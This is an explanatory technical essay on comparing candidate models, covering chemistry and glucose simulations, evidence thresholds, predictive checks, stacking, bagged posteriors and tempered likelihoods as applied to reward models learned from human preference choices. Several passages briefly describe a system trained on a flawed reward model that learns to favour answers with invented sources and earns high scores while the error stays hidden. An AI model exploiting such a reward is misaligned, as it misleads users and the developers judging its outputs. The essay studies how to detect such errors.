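ChemBench contains 57 simulated reactions, whose rates depend on seven conditions such as temperature, acidity and concentrations. The program received three preset measurements and chose 22 more. Murphy ran it three times on each reaction and counted a run as a pass if the error in the logarithm of one plus the rate was below 0.05. After 25 measurements, 78.4% of the program's runs passed, compared with 15.8% for LLM-AutoSciLab, which combines a language model with an evolutionary search for formulas.

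The program can pass without finding the right law. In one of Murphy's examples, the selected formula passed after 15 measurements, although it multiplied the true law by three unnecessary factors. In another, the true rate was a power of the concentration, but the program chose a formula that levels off at high concentrations, and failed.

GlucoseBench uses 30 virtual patients, each with 13 hidden quantities. After two preset six-hour episodes and four chosen ones, the program forecast the effects of 12 new combinations of meals and insulin. Its glucose forecasts were much better than those of every baseline, including a language model that predicted the outcomes directly. Its insulin forecasts only matched those of simpler statistical methods.

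NeuronBench tests six simulated neurons whose ion channels open and close at random. The program was given ten experiments with 20 voltage readings each, and forecast features such as the number of spikes. Candidates that left out the channels' randomness had about three times the error of those that included it. In a separate test, Murphy compared a plain neuron with one that had an extra current, holding the parameters fixed. When the channel noise was strong, the likelihood that left it out strongly favoured the wrong neuron, while the particle filter favoured the right one at every noise level. Underestimating noise can therefore lead to choosing the wrong world model, as it can with reward models.

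### What did the evidence weights contribute?

Murphy changed parts of the procedure on ChemBench and evaluated the forecasts after 15 measurements. The first comparison used all 57 reactions, and the others used 12.

| Change | Squared error as a share of the alternative's |
|---|---|
| Adding the language model's candidates to the nine standard laws | 6% |
| Choosing experiments by disagreement instead of at random, with BIC | 31% |
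| Choosing experiments by disagreement instead of at random, with SMC | 13% |
| Using BIC instead of SMC, with chosen experiments | 33% |

The extra candidates raised the pass rate by 33 percentage points. Both versions passed every time on the nine reactions whose true law was already in the original pool, so the gain came from reactions whose true law was missing from it.

BIC did better than SMC, although it is the cruder approximation to the evidence. The comparison doesn't show which method estimated the evidence more accurately, because the SMC version also averaged over parameters instead of using the best fit, and subtracted an extra 2 nats per parameter. On NeuronBench, with random channels, the two methods' errors were too close to separate.

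None of these comparisons replaces the evidence weights with equal weights, or with weights based on forecasting accuracy, so they don't show how much weighting by evidence helped. Murphy warns that the weights are "not calibrated Bayes factors", because the language model can raise the evidence by narrowing a parameter's allowed range after seeing the data. Murphy suggests fixing the ranges beforehand from physical knowledge, or judging new candidates only on later data.

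A law's weight is its share within the current pool, so it can be high even when the pool lacks a better law. In one ChemBench run, the leading law had more than 90% of the weight and a typical error of at most 5% after eight measurements, so the program cut its pool from 14 laws to six. At the fifteenth measurement the fit was no longer good enough, and the language model proposed more laws. One of these new laws became the leading law and sharply reduced the forecasting error.

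### What does a lead of 16 nats guarantee?

In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) use a fixed threshold to decide when to stop comparing models. Their simulated player faces three coloured balls, can look at only one at a time, and has to name the correct colour. The centre ball's colour determines which ball to copy: red means the left, green the centre and blue the right. The player starts with 81 candidate rules of this kind, including the true one. It adopts a rule once the log odds for that rule against all the others combined exceed 16 nats, or about 8.9 million to 1.

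The player found the true rule in 63 of 64 games. It chose where to look and what to answer partly to learn which rule applied, and needed 19.4 rounds on average. Without the incentive to learn about the rules and their parameters, it needed 28.5 rounds. When Friston and colleagues also removed the incentive to find out the balls' colours, it failed to find the rule within 64 rounds in about half the games.

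In the remaining game, the player adopted a wrong rule after six rounds. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that a high threshold can't rule this out, but it should almost never happen when the evidence is computed exactly. If the data come from a listed model, the probability that a given rival's evidence ever exceeds the true model's by a factor of $c$ is at most $1/c$. With 80 rivals, the chance of adopting a wrong rule is at most $80/e^{16}$, or about 1 in 110,000 per game. One mistake in 64 games therefore suggests that the calculated odds were too extreme. This may be because the scheme approximates the evidence by adding up fractional counts when the player is unsure of a ball's colour.

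The guarantee fails when no candidate is true. The earlier pair of reward models predict choice rates of 40% and 60% when the true rate is 50%. Their log Bayes factor follows a random walk, so it eventually reaches 16 nats in favor of one model, when the answer that model rates as more likely has been chosen 40 more times than the other. This takes 1,600 comparisons on average. A developer who waits for 16 nats is certain to adopt one of two equally wrong models. If the first model predicts 42% instead, it is slightly closer to the true rate than the second, but the developer still adopts the worse model about 14% of the time.

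In the game, a player that adopts a wrong rule will start getting answers wrong, which should reveal the mistake. The more firmly it has committed to the rule, the more slowly it recovers. Friston and colleagues suggest multiplying the adopted rule's counts by a large number, such as 512, to stop further exploration. The player might then need hundreds of contrary results for the same arrangement of balls before it changed its prediction.

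### Rejecting a simulator outright

Many world models are simulators that can generate data but whose likelihood can't be calculated. In *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026) estimate the evidence from simulations alone. They draw parameters from the prior, simulate a dataset from each draw, and train a neural network to estimate the probability density of such datasets. The network's density at the real dataset is the estimated evidence. To check the network, they test whether a classifier can tell datasets generated by the network from those generated by the simulator.

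The same estimate gives Bayes factors and supports a test like Keeley and Shafieloo's, which compares a model's evidence for the real data with its evidence for datasets simulated from the model. For example, a researcher might reject the model if fewer than 5% of the simulated datasets have lower evidence than the real one.

The test can miss a wrong model, though. Chatha and colleagues simulated 1,000 small epidemics, each with 100 people and ten time steps, from a model in which infected people recover and become immune. At the 5% level, the test rejected this true model 3.6% of the time. It rejected a model in which nobody recovers only 42% of the time, and rejected one in which the risk of infection never changes about as often. It hardly ever rejected a model in which immunity wears off. When immunity fades slowly, ten time steps of data look much the same under that model as under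 the true one, so a longer observation period might help more than a better estimate of the evidence.

### Changing the complexity penalty afterwards

Gloeckler and colleagues let researchers adjust the preference for simple models without retraining anything. They build models from a library of components, and the prior includes each component with probability $\lambda$. Their network learns to infer the model for any value of $\lambda$, so a researcher can change it after seeing the data. Including a component changes a model's log prior by

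$$\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

The log prior odds are zero at $\lambda = 0.5$ and −2.2 nats at $\lambda = 0.1$, which is close to the extra penalty per parameter in Murphy's SMC version. For the original 20 comparisons of long and short answers, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.1 would reduce the probability of a length preference from 76% to 26%, while the Bayes factor would stay at 3.2.

In a curve-fitting example, a low setting of $\lambda$ gave an equation with two components and a high setting gave one with nine. Both fitted the observed range, but the complex models' predictions became less accurate and less certain outside it, so held-out points from inside the range might not show which setting to use.

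The network also performed well on brain scans, where it inferred how many nerve-fibre directions each small region contained. Its model probabilities closely matched those from likelihood-based evidence ($R^2 = 0.97$). With a larger library of 21 components, it could not reliably distinguish similar or equivalent models.

### Which parts carry over to reward models?

Most of the methods for comparing world models also work for reward models. Lists of candidates, evidence weights, complexity penalties and proposals from a language model can all be used with people's choices as the data. A developer can also select comparisons as Murphy's program selects experiments. In the earlier example, one reward model rewarded only accuracy and another also rewarded a confident tone. If the second describes the choices correctly, the original comparisons favour it by an average of 0.07 nats each. Pairs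 of equally accurate answers that differ in tone would raise this to 0.11, because the first model gives the confident answer a 50% chance of being chosen and the second gives it 73%.

This doesn't help with the third candidate from that example, which treats the effect of tone as a mistake. It always predicts the same choices as the second, so their disagreement score is zero for every pair of answers.

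Glucose sensors are noisy and lag behind the blood, so their readings need interpretation too, but a technician can test a sensor against blood samples. In reward learning, the choice model plays the sensor's role, and researchers can test it directly only where they know the reward, as in the laboratory studies described earlier.

The predictive check carries over only partly to reward models. It can show that a reward model predicts choices badly and prompt a search for new candidates. But it wouldn't flag the model that rewards confidence, because that model matches the observed choice rates exactly.

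The difference matters most once a system starts to act on its models. When a world model is wrong about a new situation, the outcome will often differ from its forecast, as the fifteenth measurement did in the ChemBench run. But a system whose reward model overvalues answers with invented sources finds such answers and receives high scores. The scores don't reveal the error, so the developer has to ask people to judge the new answers.

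## What can be done when no candidate is right?

An analyst can find some errors only by collecting new judgments, but can learn a good deal from the existing comparisons. The two reward models that predict choice rates of 40% and 60%, when the true rate is 50%, are a good test of the available methods. If annotators choose the long answer in 516 of 1,000 comparisons, ordinary Bayesian comparison gives the 60% model a posterior probability of 99.9998%. A remedy should at least remove that confidence and ideally lead to the right prediction.

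### Could the model have produced these data?

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from a fitted model. The analyst draws parameters from the posterior, simulates a set of choices from each draw, and checks whether some feature of the real choices is unusual among the simulated ones.

The two models here have no parameters, so the simulation is simple. The 60% model produces about 600 long answers in 1,000 comparisons, with a standard deviation of 15.5. The real count of 516 is 5.4 standard deviations too low for that model and 7.5 too high for the 40% model. The check therefore rejects both, although the Bayes factor favours the 60% model by 430,000 to 1.

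The analyst can check any feature of the data. In the earlier example with technical and casual questions, Model 1 fits the overall rate of 75%, so a check on the total count finds nothing wrong. A check on the technical questions alone reveals the misfit. If half of 1,000 questions are technical, Model 1 predicts 375 long answers among those 500, with a standard deviation of about 12, but annotators choose the long answer for 450. The analyst finds this only by thinking to separate the two kinds of question.

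In small samples, the Bayes factor can become decisive before there is enough data for the check to detect that a model is wrong. If annotators choose the long answer in 56 of 100 comparisons, the 60% model gets a posterior probability of 99.2%, and it also passes the check, because 56 is less than one standard deviation below 60. In very large samples, the check rejects even models that are almost right. With a million comparisons, it would reject a model that predicts 50% if the true rate were 50.3%. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, call this situation awkward, because real data hardly ever come exactly from a simple model and a large enough sample will always reveal the mismatch.

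### Cross-validation

Cross-validation fits a model to some of the choices and scores its predictions of the rest. It looks like a rival to the evidence, but Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that the log evidence is a sum of cross-validation scores:

$$\ln Z = \sum_{p=1}^{n} S_{\mathrm{CV}}(p)$$

Here $S_{\mathrm{CV}}(p)$ is the average log probability of a held-out choice, over every way of holding out $p$ of the $n$ choices. We can check this by hand with three comparisons. Suppose annotators choose the long answer twice and the short one once, and Model 1 has its usual uniform prior on the choice rate.

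| Choices held out | Choices used for fitting | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.924 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.868 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Total | | −2.485 |

The total is $\ln(1/12)$, and 1/12 is Model 1's evidence for that sequence.

The row with no fitting data scores only the prior. In a large dataset, a tenth of the terms are predictions fitted, on average, to less than 5% of the data. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls it a bit odd to hold out as much as the whole dataset. Fong and Holmes suggest dropping the terms with little training data, for instance by always fitting to at least 10% or 50% of the choices. This gives the conditional marginal likelihood described earlier, averaged over all orders of the data.

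One test used 100 points scattered around a sloping line. With a very wide prior on the slope (a standard deviation of 100), the evidence favoured a flat line over the true model by 2.0 nats. Scores that always used at least half the data for fitting favoured the true model by 3.5 nats with that prior and by 3.7 nats with a much narrower one.

Cross-validation doesn't help with the 40% and 60% models. They have no parameters to fit, so holding out a choice doesn't change their predictions, and their leave-one-out scores still differ by 13.0 nats. Dropping the early terms removes the effect of a bad prior, but the problem here is that both models are wrong by the same amount.

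### Stacking

Stacking drops the assumption that one candidate is right and looks for the best combination. Yao and colleagues choose non-negative weights $w_k$ that sum to 1 and maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{k} w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$$

where $y_{-i}$ means all the choices except the $i$th. In the tied example, a weight of $w$ on the 60% model gives a predicted rate of $0.4 + 0.2w$. The score is highest when this matches the observed 51.6%, so $w = 0.58$. As the data grow, $w$ settles at 1/2 and the combination predicts 50%, exactly the true rate, although neither model can predict it alone. On the 1,000 comparisons, the combination's log score is 14.4 nats higher than that of the 60% model.

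The method takes little computation beyond fitting each model once. Yao and colleagues avoid refitting for every held-out choice by reweighting one set of posterior samples. Each sample's weight is one over the probability it assigned to the held-out choice. Because a few huge weights can make this unstable, Yao and colleagues smooth the largest 20% by fitting a Pareto distribution to them, and refit the model for any held-out choice where the Pareto fit shows that the weights are still unreliable. *Nested Sampling with Slice-within-Gibbs* points out that methods of this kind only process samples from an existing run, so they complement nested sampling.

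Yao and colleagues tested stacking on data similar to preference data, which recorded whether each of 3,020 households in Bangladesh switched from an arsenic-contaminated well to a safer one. All eight candidates were logistic regressions. Stacking gave most of the weight to a model with flexible curves for distance and arsenic level, and very little to the most complicated model. The simplest model received a weight of 0.09, even though it was a special case of the leading model. Yao and colleagues suggest that the simplest model helped by flattening an implausible wiggle in the leading model's curve at short distances.

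Stacking is also insensitive to duplicates. If a developer adds nine near-copies of the 40% model and gives every model equal prior probability, the 40% prediction starts with ten times the prior probability of its rival. Stacking would still produce the same combined prediction. This matters when a language model proposes the candidates, because it may propose many versions of the same idea.

Small samples make the weights unstable. With 20 comparisons and a true rate of 50%, the observed rate would be 40% or lower, or 60% or higher, in about half of all datasets, and stacking would then put the whole weight on one model. A combination also can't predict a rate outside the range of its members' predictions. If the candidates were the 40% and 42% models, stacking would put the whole weight on the 42% model.

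Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, repeats a related limit that Yao and colleagues acknowledge, which is that a weighted average can't reproduce effects that combine in some other way. Suppose accuracy and length each add 1 to the log-odds of a choice, and each candidate includes only one of them. When one answer is both more accurate and longer, annotators choose it 88% of the time. Each candidate's best fit predicts 69%, and so does every average of the two. A single model with both features would predict the correct rate, and Yao and colleagues prefer to build such a model when it is practical. In the tied example, Model 1 serves as the broader model because it allows any choice rate. Its evidence on the 1,000 comparisons is about 70,000 times that of the 60% model.

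Stacking poses a further difficulty for reward learning because it combines predictions, while an optimiser needs a score. If three reward models have strong preferences, they might rank three answers from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. With equal weights, the combination predicts that A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. No reward function can represent these cyclic preferences, even if the combination predicts the choices well.

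### Bagged posteriors

*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) keeps the posterior probabilities but averages them over bootstrap datasets like those described earlier. With 516 long answers out of 1,000, this average is 84% for the 60% model.

A short derivation shows why the near-certainty disappears. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of one comparison's contribution to the log Bayes factor, which is 0.405 here. When the models are tied, the log Bayes factor for a dataset of $n$ comparisons is approximately $\sigma\sqrt{n}\,W$, where $W$ is a standard normal variable. Redrawing the comparisons adds noise of the same size, so a bootstrap dataset has

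$$\ln B^* \approx \sigma\sqrt{n}\,(W + \varepsilon)$$

with $\varepsilon$ another standard normal variable. For large $n$, the posterior probability of the favoured model is close to 1, so each bootstrap dataset contributes nearly 1 if $W + \varepsilon$ is positive and nearly 0 if it is negative. The average is the probability that $\varepsilon$ exceeds $-W$, which is $\Phi(W)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Feeding a normal variable into its own cumulative distribution always gives a uniform result. Across datasets, the bagged probability is therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only 2% of datasets give one model more than 99%.

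Smaller bootstrap datasets make the result more cautious. If each contains $M$ comparisons, the average becomes $\Phi(\sqrt{M/n}\;W)$, which approaches 1/2 as $M/n$ shrinks, provided $M$ still grows fast enough. Huggins and Miller recommend $M = n^{0.95}$ by default, and $M = n^{0.75}$ when the models are probably badly wrong and data are plentiful. For 1,000 comparisons, $M$ is then 708 or 178, and the probability of the 60% model falls to 80% or 66% respectively.

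Bagging also helps in near-ties. Yang and Zhu found that when the models predict 42% and 60%, the worse one gets more than 99% of the ordinary posterior probability in 14.8% of datasets of 1,000 comparisons. Bagging reduces this to about 0.15%. However, it also lowers confidence somewhat when a candidate is right. If the true rate is 60% and annotators choose the long answer in 60 of 100 comparisons, the bagged probability of the correct model is 97% instead of 99.97%.

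The main drawback is the amount of computation, since Huggins and Miller use about 100 bootstrap datasets and each needs its own fit. If one nested sampling run takes eight days on one processor, 100 runs would take more than two years of processor time, although they can run in parallel.

They also use bagging to measure misspecification. The analyst picks a "litmus" model that is flexible enough to be right if any candidate is, and compares the ordinary posterior variance $v$ of a parameter with its bagged variance $v^*$. With full-sized bootstrap datasets, the mismatch index is

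$$\mathcal{I} = 1 - \frac{2v}{v^*}$$

For a correct model, bagging doubles the variance and the index is zero. In the tied example, the litmus model would be Model 1, which describes independent choices correctly, so the index would be about zero even though both candidates are wrong. The index is better at detecting dependence, but the analyst has to resample whole annotators, because resampling single choices would hide the dependence. In the earlier example of 100 annotators who each make 10 correlated choices, resampling whole annotators gives an index of 0.47, well above the suggested cutoff of 0.3, and the bagged probability of the 60% model drops from 84% to about 73%.

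### Raising the likelihood to a power

Tempering raises the likelihood to a power $s$ below 1, and one nested sampling run gives the evidence at every such power. For the original 20 comparisons with $s = 1/2$, the three-round run with four live points estimates Model 1's evidence as $1.6 \times 10^{-3}$, while the exact value is $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$. The exact Bayes factor against indifference falls from 3.2 to 1.2. Taking the square root of the original Bayes factor would give 1.8, which is wrong because the power has to be applied to the likelihood before averaging over the prior.

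For the 40% and 60% models there is nothing to average over, so the power simply multiplies the log Bayes factor:

$$\ln B_s = 0.405\,s\,(2x - n)$$

Here $x$ is the number of long answers. The difference $2x - n$ still grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so a fixed power delays polarisation but doesn't prevent it. At $s = 0.1$, reaching the same degree of polarisation takes 100 times as many comparisons.

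Miller and Dunson's power shrinks as data accumulate. They suppose that ideal data follow the model but that something has slightly corrupted them, and they calculate the posterior given only that the ideal data are close to the observed data. When closeness means a small KL divergence and the size of the tolerance has an exponential prior with mean $1/\alpha$, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

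$$s_n = \frac{1}{1 + n/\alpha}$$

The effective number of comparisons, $n s_n$, then cannot exceed $\alpha$. For choice rates near 50%, a tolerance of $\epsilon$ in the rate corresponds to $\alpha = 1/(2\epsilon^2)$. This gives $\alpha = 1{,}250$ for a tolerance of two percentage points and $\alpha = 50$ for ten.

| Method | Probability of the 60% model after 516 in 1,000 | Datasets of 1,000 giving one model over 99% | Datasets of 1,000,000 giving one model over 99% |
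|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 99.9998% | 73% | 99% |
| Fixed power of 0.1 | 79% | 0.03% | 91% |
| Coarsened, tolerance of 2 points | 99.9% | 51% | Almost none |
| Coarsened, tolerance of 10 points | 65% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Bagged, full-sized datasets | 84% | 2% | 2% |

The two models miss the true rate by ten points, so a tolerance of two points is too small to prevent overconfidence at 1,000 comparisons. The same tolerance does prevent it at a million comparisons, because the power shrinks faster than the log Bayes factor grows.

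Miller and Dunson tested coarsening on the same hypotheses as Model 0 and Model 1, a rate of exactly 50% against a uniform prior on the rate, with a tolerance of two percentage points. When the true rate was 51%, the ordinary posterior eventually rejected 50%, while the coarsened one continued to favour it. With unlimited data, their formula gives odds of about 22 to 1 in favour of 50% if the true rate is 51%, and about 290 to 1 against it if the true rate is 56%. The method still detects differences larger than the tolerance, but the analyst has to choose that tolerance, and a large one discards information if the model is better than expected.

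Raising the likelihood to a single power also weakens every comparison equally, even if only a few are corrupt. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) instead reweights individual comparisons. It measures corruption by total variation distance, which suits data in which annotators clicked at random on a small share of the pairs. Jewson also notes that one power can't in general correct the uncertainty of every parameter at once.

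### A regression in which Bayesian inference fails

Misspecification can cause trouble even when candidates aren't tied. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed that standard Bayesian inference can choose badly when one candidate is clearly best. Their candidates were linear regressions with between 0 and 50 predictors. The true relationship used the first four, each with a coefficient of 0.1. For each data point they tossed a coin. If it landed heads, they set all predictors and the outcome to exactly zero; otherwise, the outcome followed the true relationship plus noise. The candidates wrongly assumed the same noise level everywhere. Something similar would happen with numerical ratings if half the answers were blank and annotators always rated them zero.

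The posterior favoured models with far too many predictors, even though the blank points lie exactly on the correct line. Up to about 100 data points, the squared prediction error was around three times the best achievable. Allowing up to 100 predictors delayed the recovery. When the noise really was constant, standard Bayesian inference performed very well with either limit.

They explain that the posterior's average prediction can have a better log score than any single model in it. The same happens with the 40% and 60% models, which each lose 0.714 nats per comparison, while an even average of the two loses 0.693. In the regression, uncertain coefficients widen the predictions only where the predictors are nonzero, which resembles the real pattern of noise. The extra predictors therefore improve the average prediction's log score, even though they make the fitted line worse. AIC, BIC and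 several forms of cross-validation also had severe problems on these data.

Their repair, SafeBayes, tempers the likelihood with a power they call the learning rate, and chooses it from the data. For each of a grid of powers from 1 down to $2^{-8}$, it goes through the data in order and adds up

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p_s(\theta \mid D_{<i})}\big[-\ln p(y_i \mid \theta)\big]$$

where $p_s$ is the tempered posterior from the earlier data. It then picks the power with the lowest total. This is the expected loss from predicting with one randomly drawn parameter setting, so a posterior gets no credit for predictions that are good only on average. In the experiment, SafeBayes soon settled on the right four predictors. It needed about twice as many data points as when the noise was constant, as one would expect when half of them carry almost no information. When the model was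 correct, it did slightly worse than standard inference.

Choosing the power by the ordinary forecasting score, as the evidence would, failed in the regression because it picked values close to 1. In the tied example, the ordinary score works better than SafeBayes. It favours small powers, which keep the forecast near 50%, whereas SafeBayes has no basis for choosing a power because the expected loss of a single draw is 0.714 nats at every power. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their experiment as evilly chosen and say that whether such failures occur in real data needs further study.

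### Scores other than the log probability

The evidence uses log probabilities, and a different score can change which wrong model comes out best. Shao, Jacob and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score*, use a score based on the slope and curvature of the predicted density $p$. For a single number $y$, such as a rating, it is

$$\mathcal{H}(y, p) = 2\,\frac{d^2 \ln p(y)}{dy^2} + \left(\frac{d \ln p(y)}{dy}\right)^2$$

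and lower is better. Multiplying $p$ by a constant leaves both derivatives unchanged, so the arbitrary constant in an improper prior drops out. In their example of normally distributed data with an unknown mean, widening the prior worsens the log score without limit, but the Hyvärinen score approaches a fixed value.

The original score doesn't apply to a choice between two answers, because there is no derivative with respect to which answer someone picked. Shao and colleagues developed a modified version for discrete data, specifically animal counts. It is less useful for pairwise choices, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 and so there is no unknown constant to remove.

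The quadratic score does apply to choices. It penalizes a model by the square of one minus the probability it gave to the choice made, so the penalty for a single choice is at most 1. Earlier, random clicks on 4% of pairs lowered the best-fitting weight on the true reward difference from 1 to 0.47. Under the quadratic score, the best-fitting weight is 0.95, and the fitted model predicts the correct 72% for close pairs. However, rare choices have little effect on the score even when they matter, for example when 2% of annotators reject an answer because they spotted something dangerous in it.

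Neither score breaks the tie between the 40% and 60% models. Under the quadratic score, each choice changes the difference between their totals by 0.2 in one direction or the other, so the difference is again a random walk. Turning such a score into posterior probabilities also requires choosing a scale, because doubling the loss would double the apparent evidence. Jewson reviews several ways to set that scale.

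### Rewards for answers nobody compared

All these methods reuse the comparisons the developer already has. In the earlier example with 10,000 comparisons, reward model A predicted ordinary choices correctly but wrongly favoured answers with invented sources, which appeared in only 10 pairs. Model B had the opposite strengths. Stacking the two would put about 80% of the weight on A, which is a good compromise for predicting this dataset. But the combination would be bad for training a language model, because it would predict that annotators choose the answer with the invented source 74% of the time, when the true rate is 10%.

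If the data contained no such pairs, bootstrap datasets wouldn't contain any either. Revealing the error would require new comparisons, because no choice of weights, power or score could reveal it from the existing data.

### A procedure for the analyst

1. Repeat the nested sampling run with new random seeds and with more slice steps. A change larger than the reported error means that the evidence is numerically wrong.
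2. Recalculate the Bayes factor under other defensible priors. If the ranking changes, score the models only after they have trained on part of the data.
3. Find pairs of answers on which the candidates predict different choices. If there are none, more data of the same kind can't separate them.
4. Simulate choices from every candidate and compare them with the real ones, separately for each kind of question and each annotator. This can show that all the candidates are poor, including the winner.
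5. Resample whole annotators and average the posterior probabilities. A winner that drops from 99% to 80% depends on who happened to be in the sample.
6. Stack the candidates. If the combination predicts held-out choices much better than the best single model, build a larger model that contains what the others have in common with the data.
7. Train a language model on the chosen reward, and ask people to compare its highest-scoring answers with ordinary ones. This can expose errors in the reward that the original comparisons were too few, or too similar, to show.
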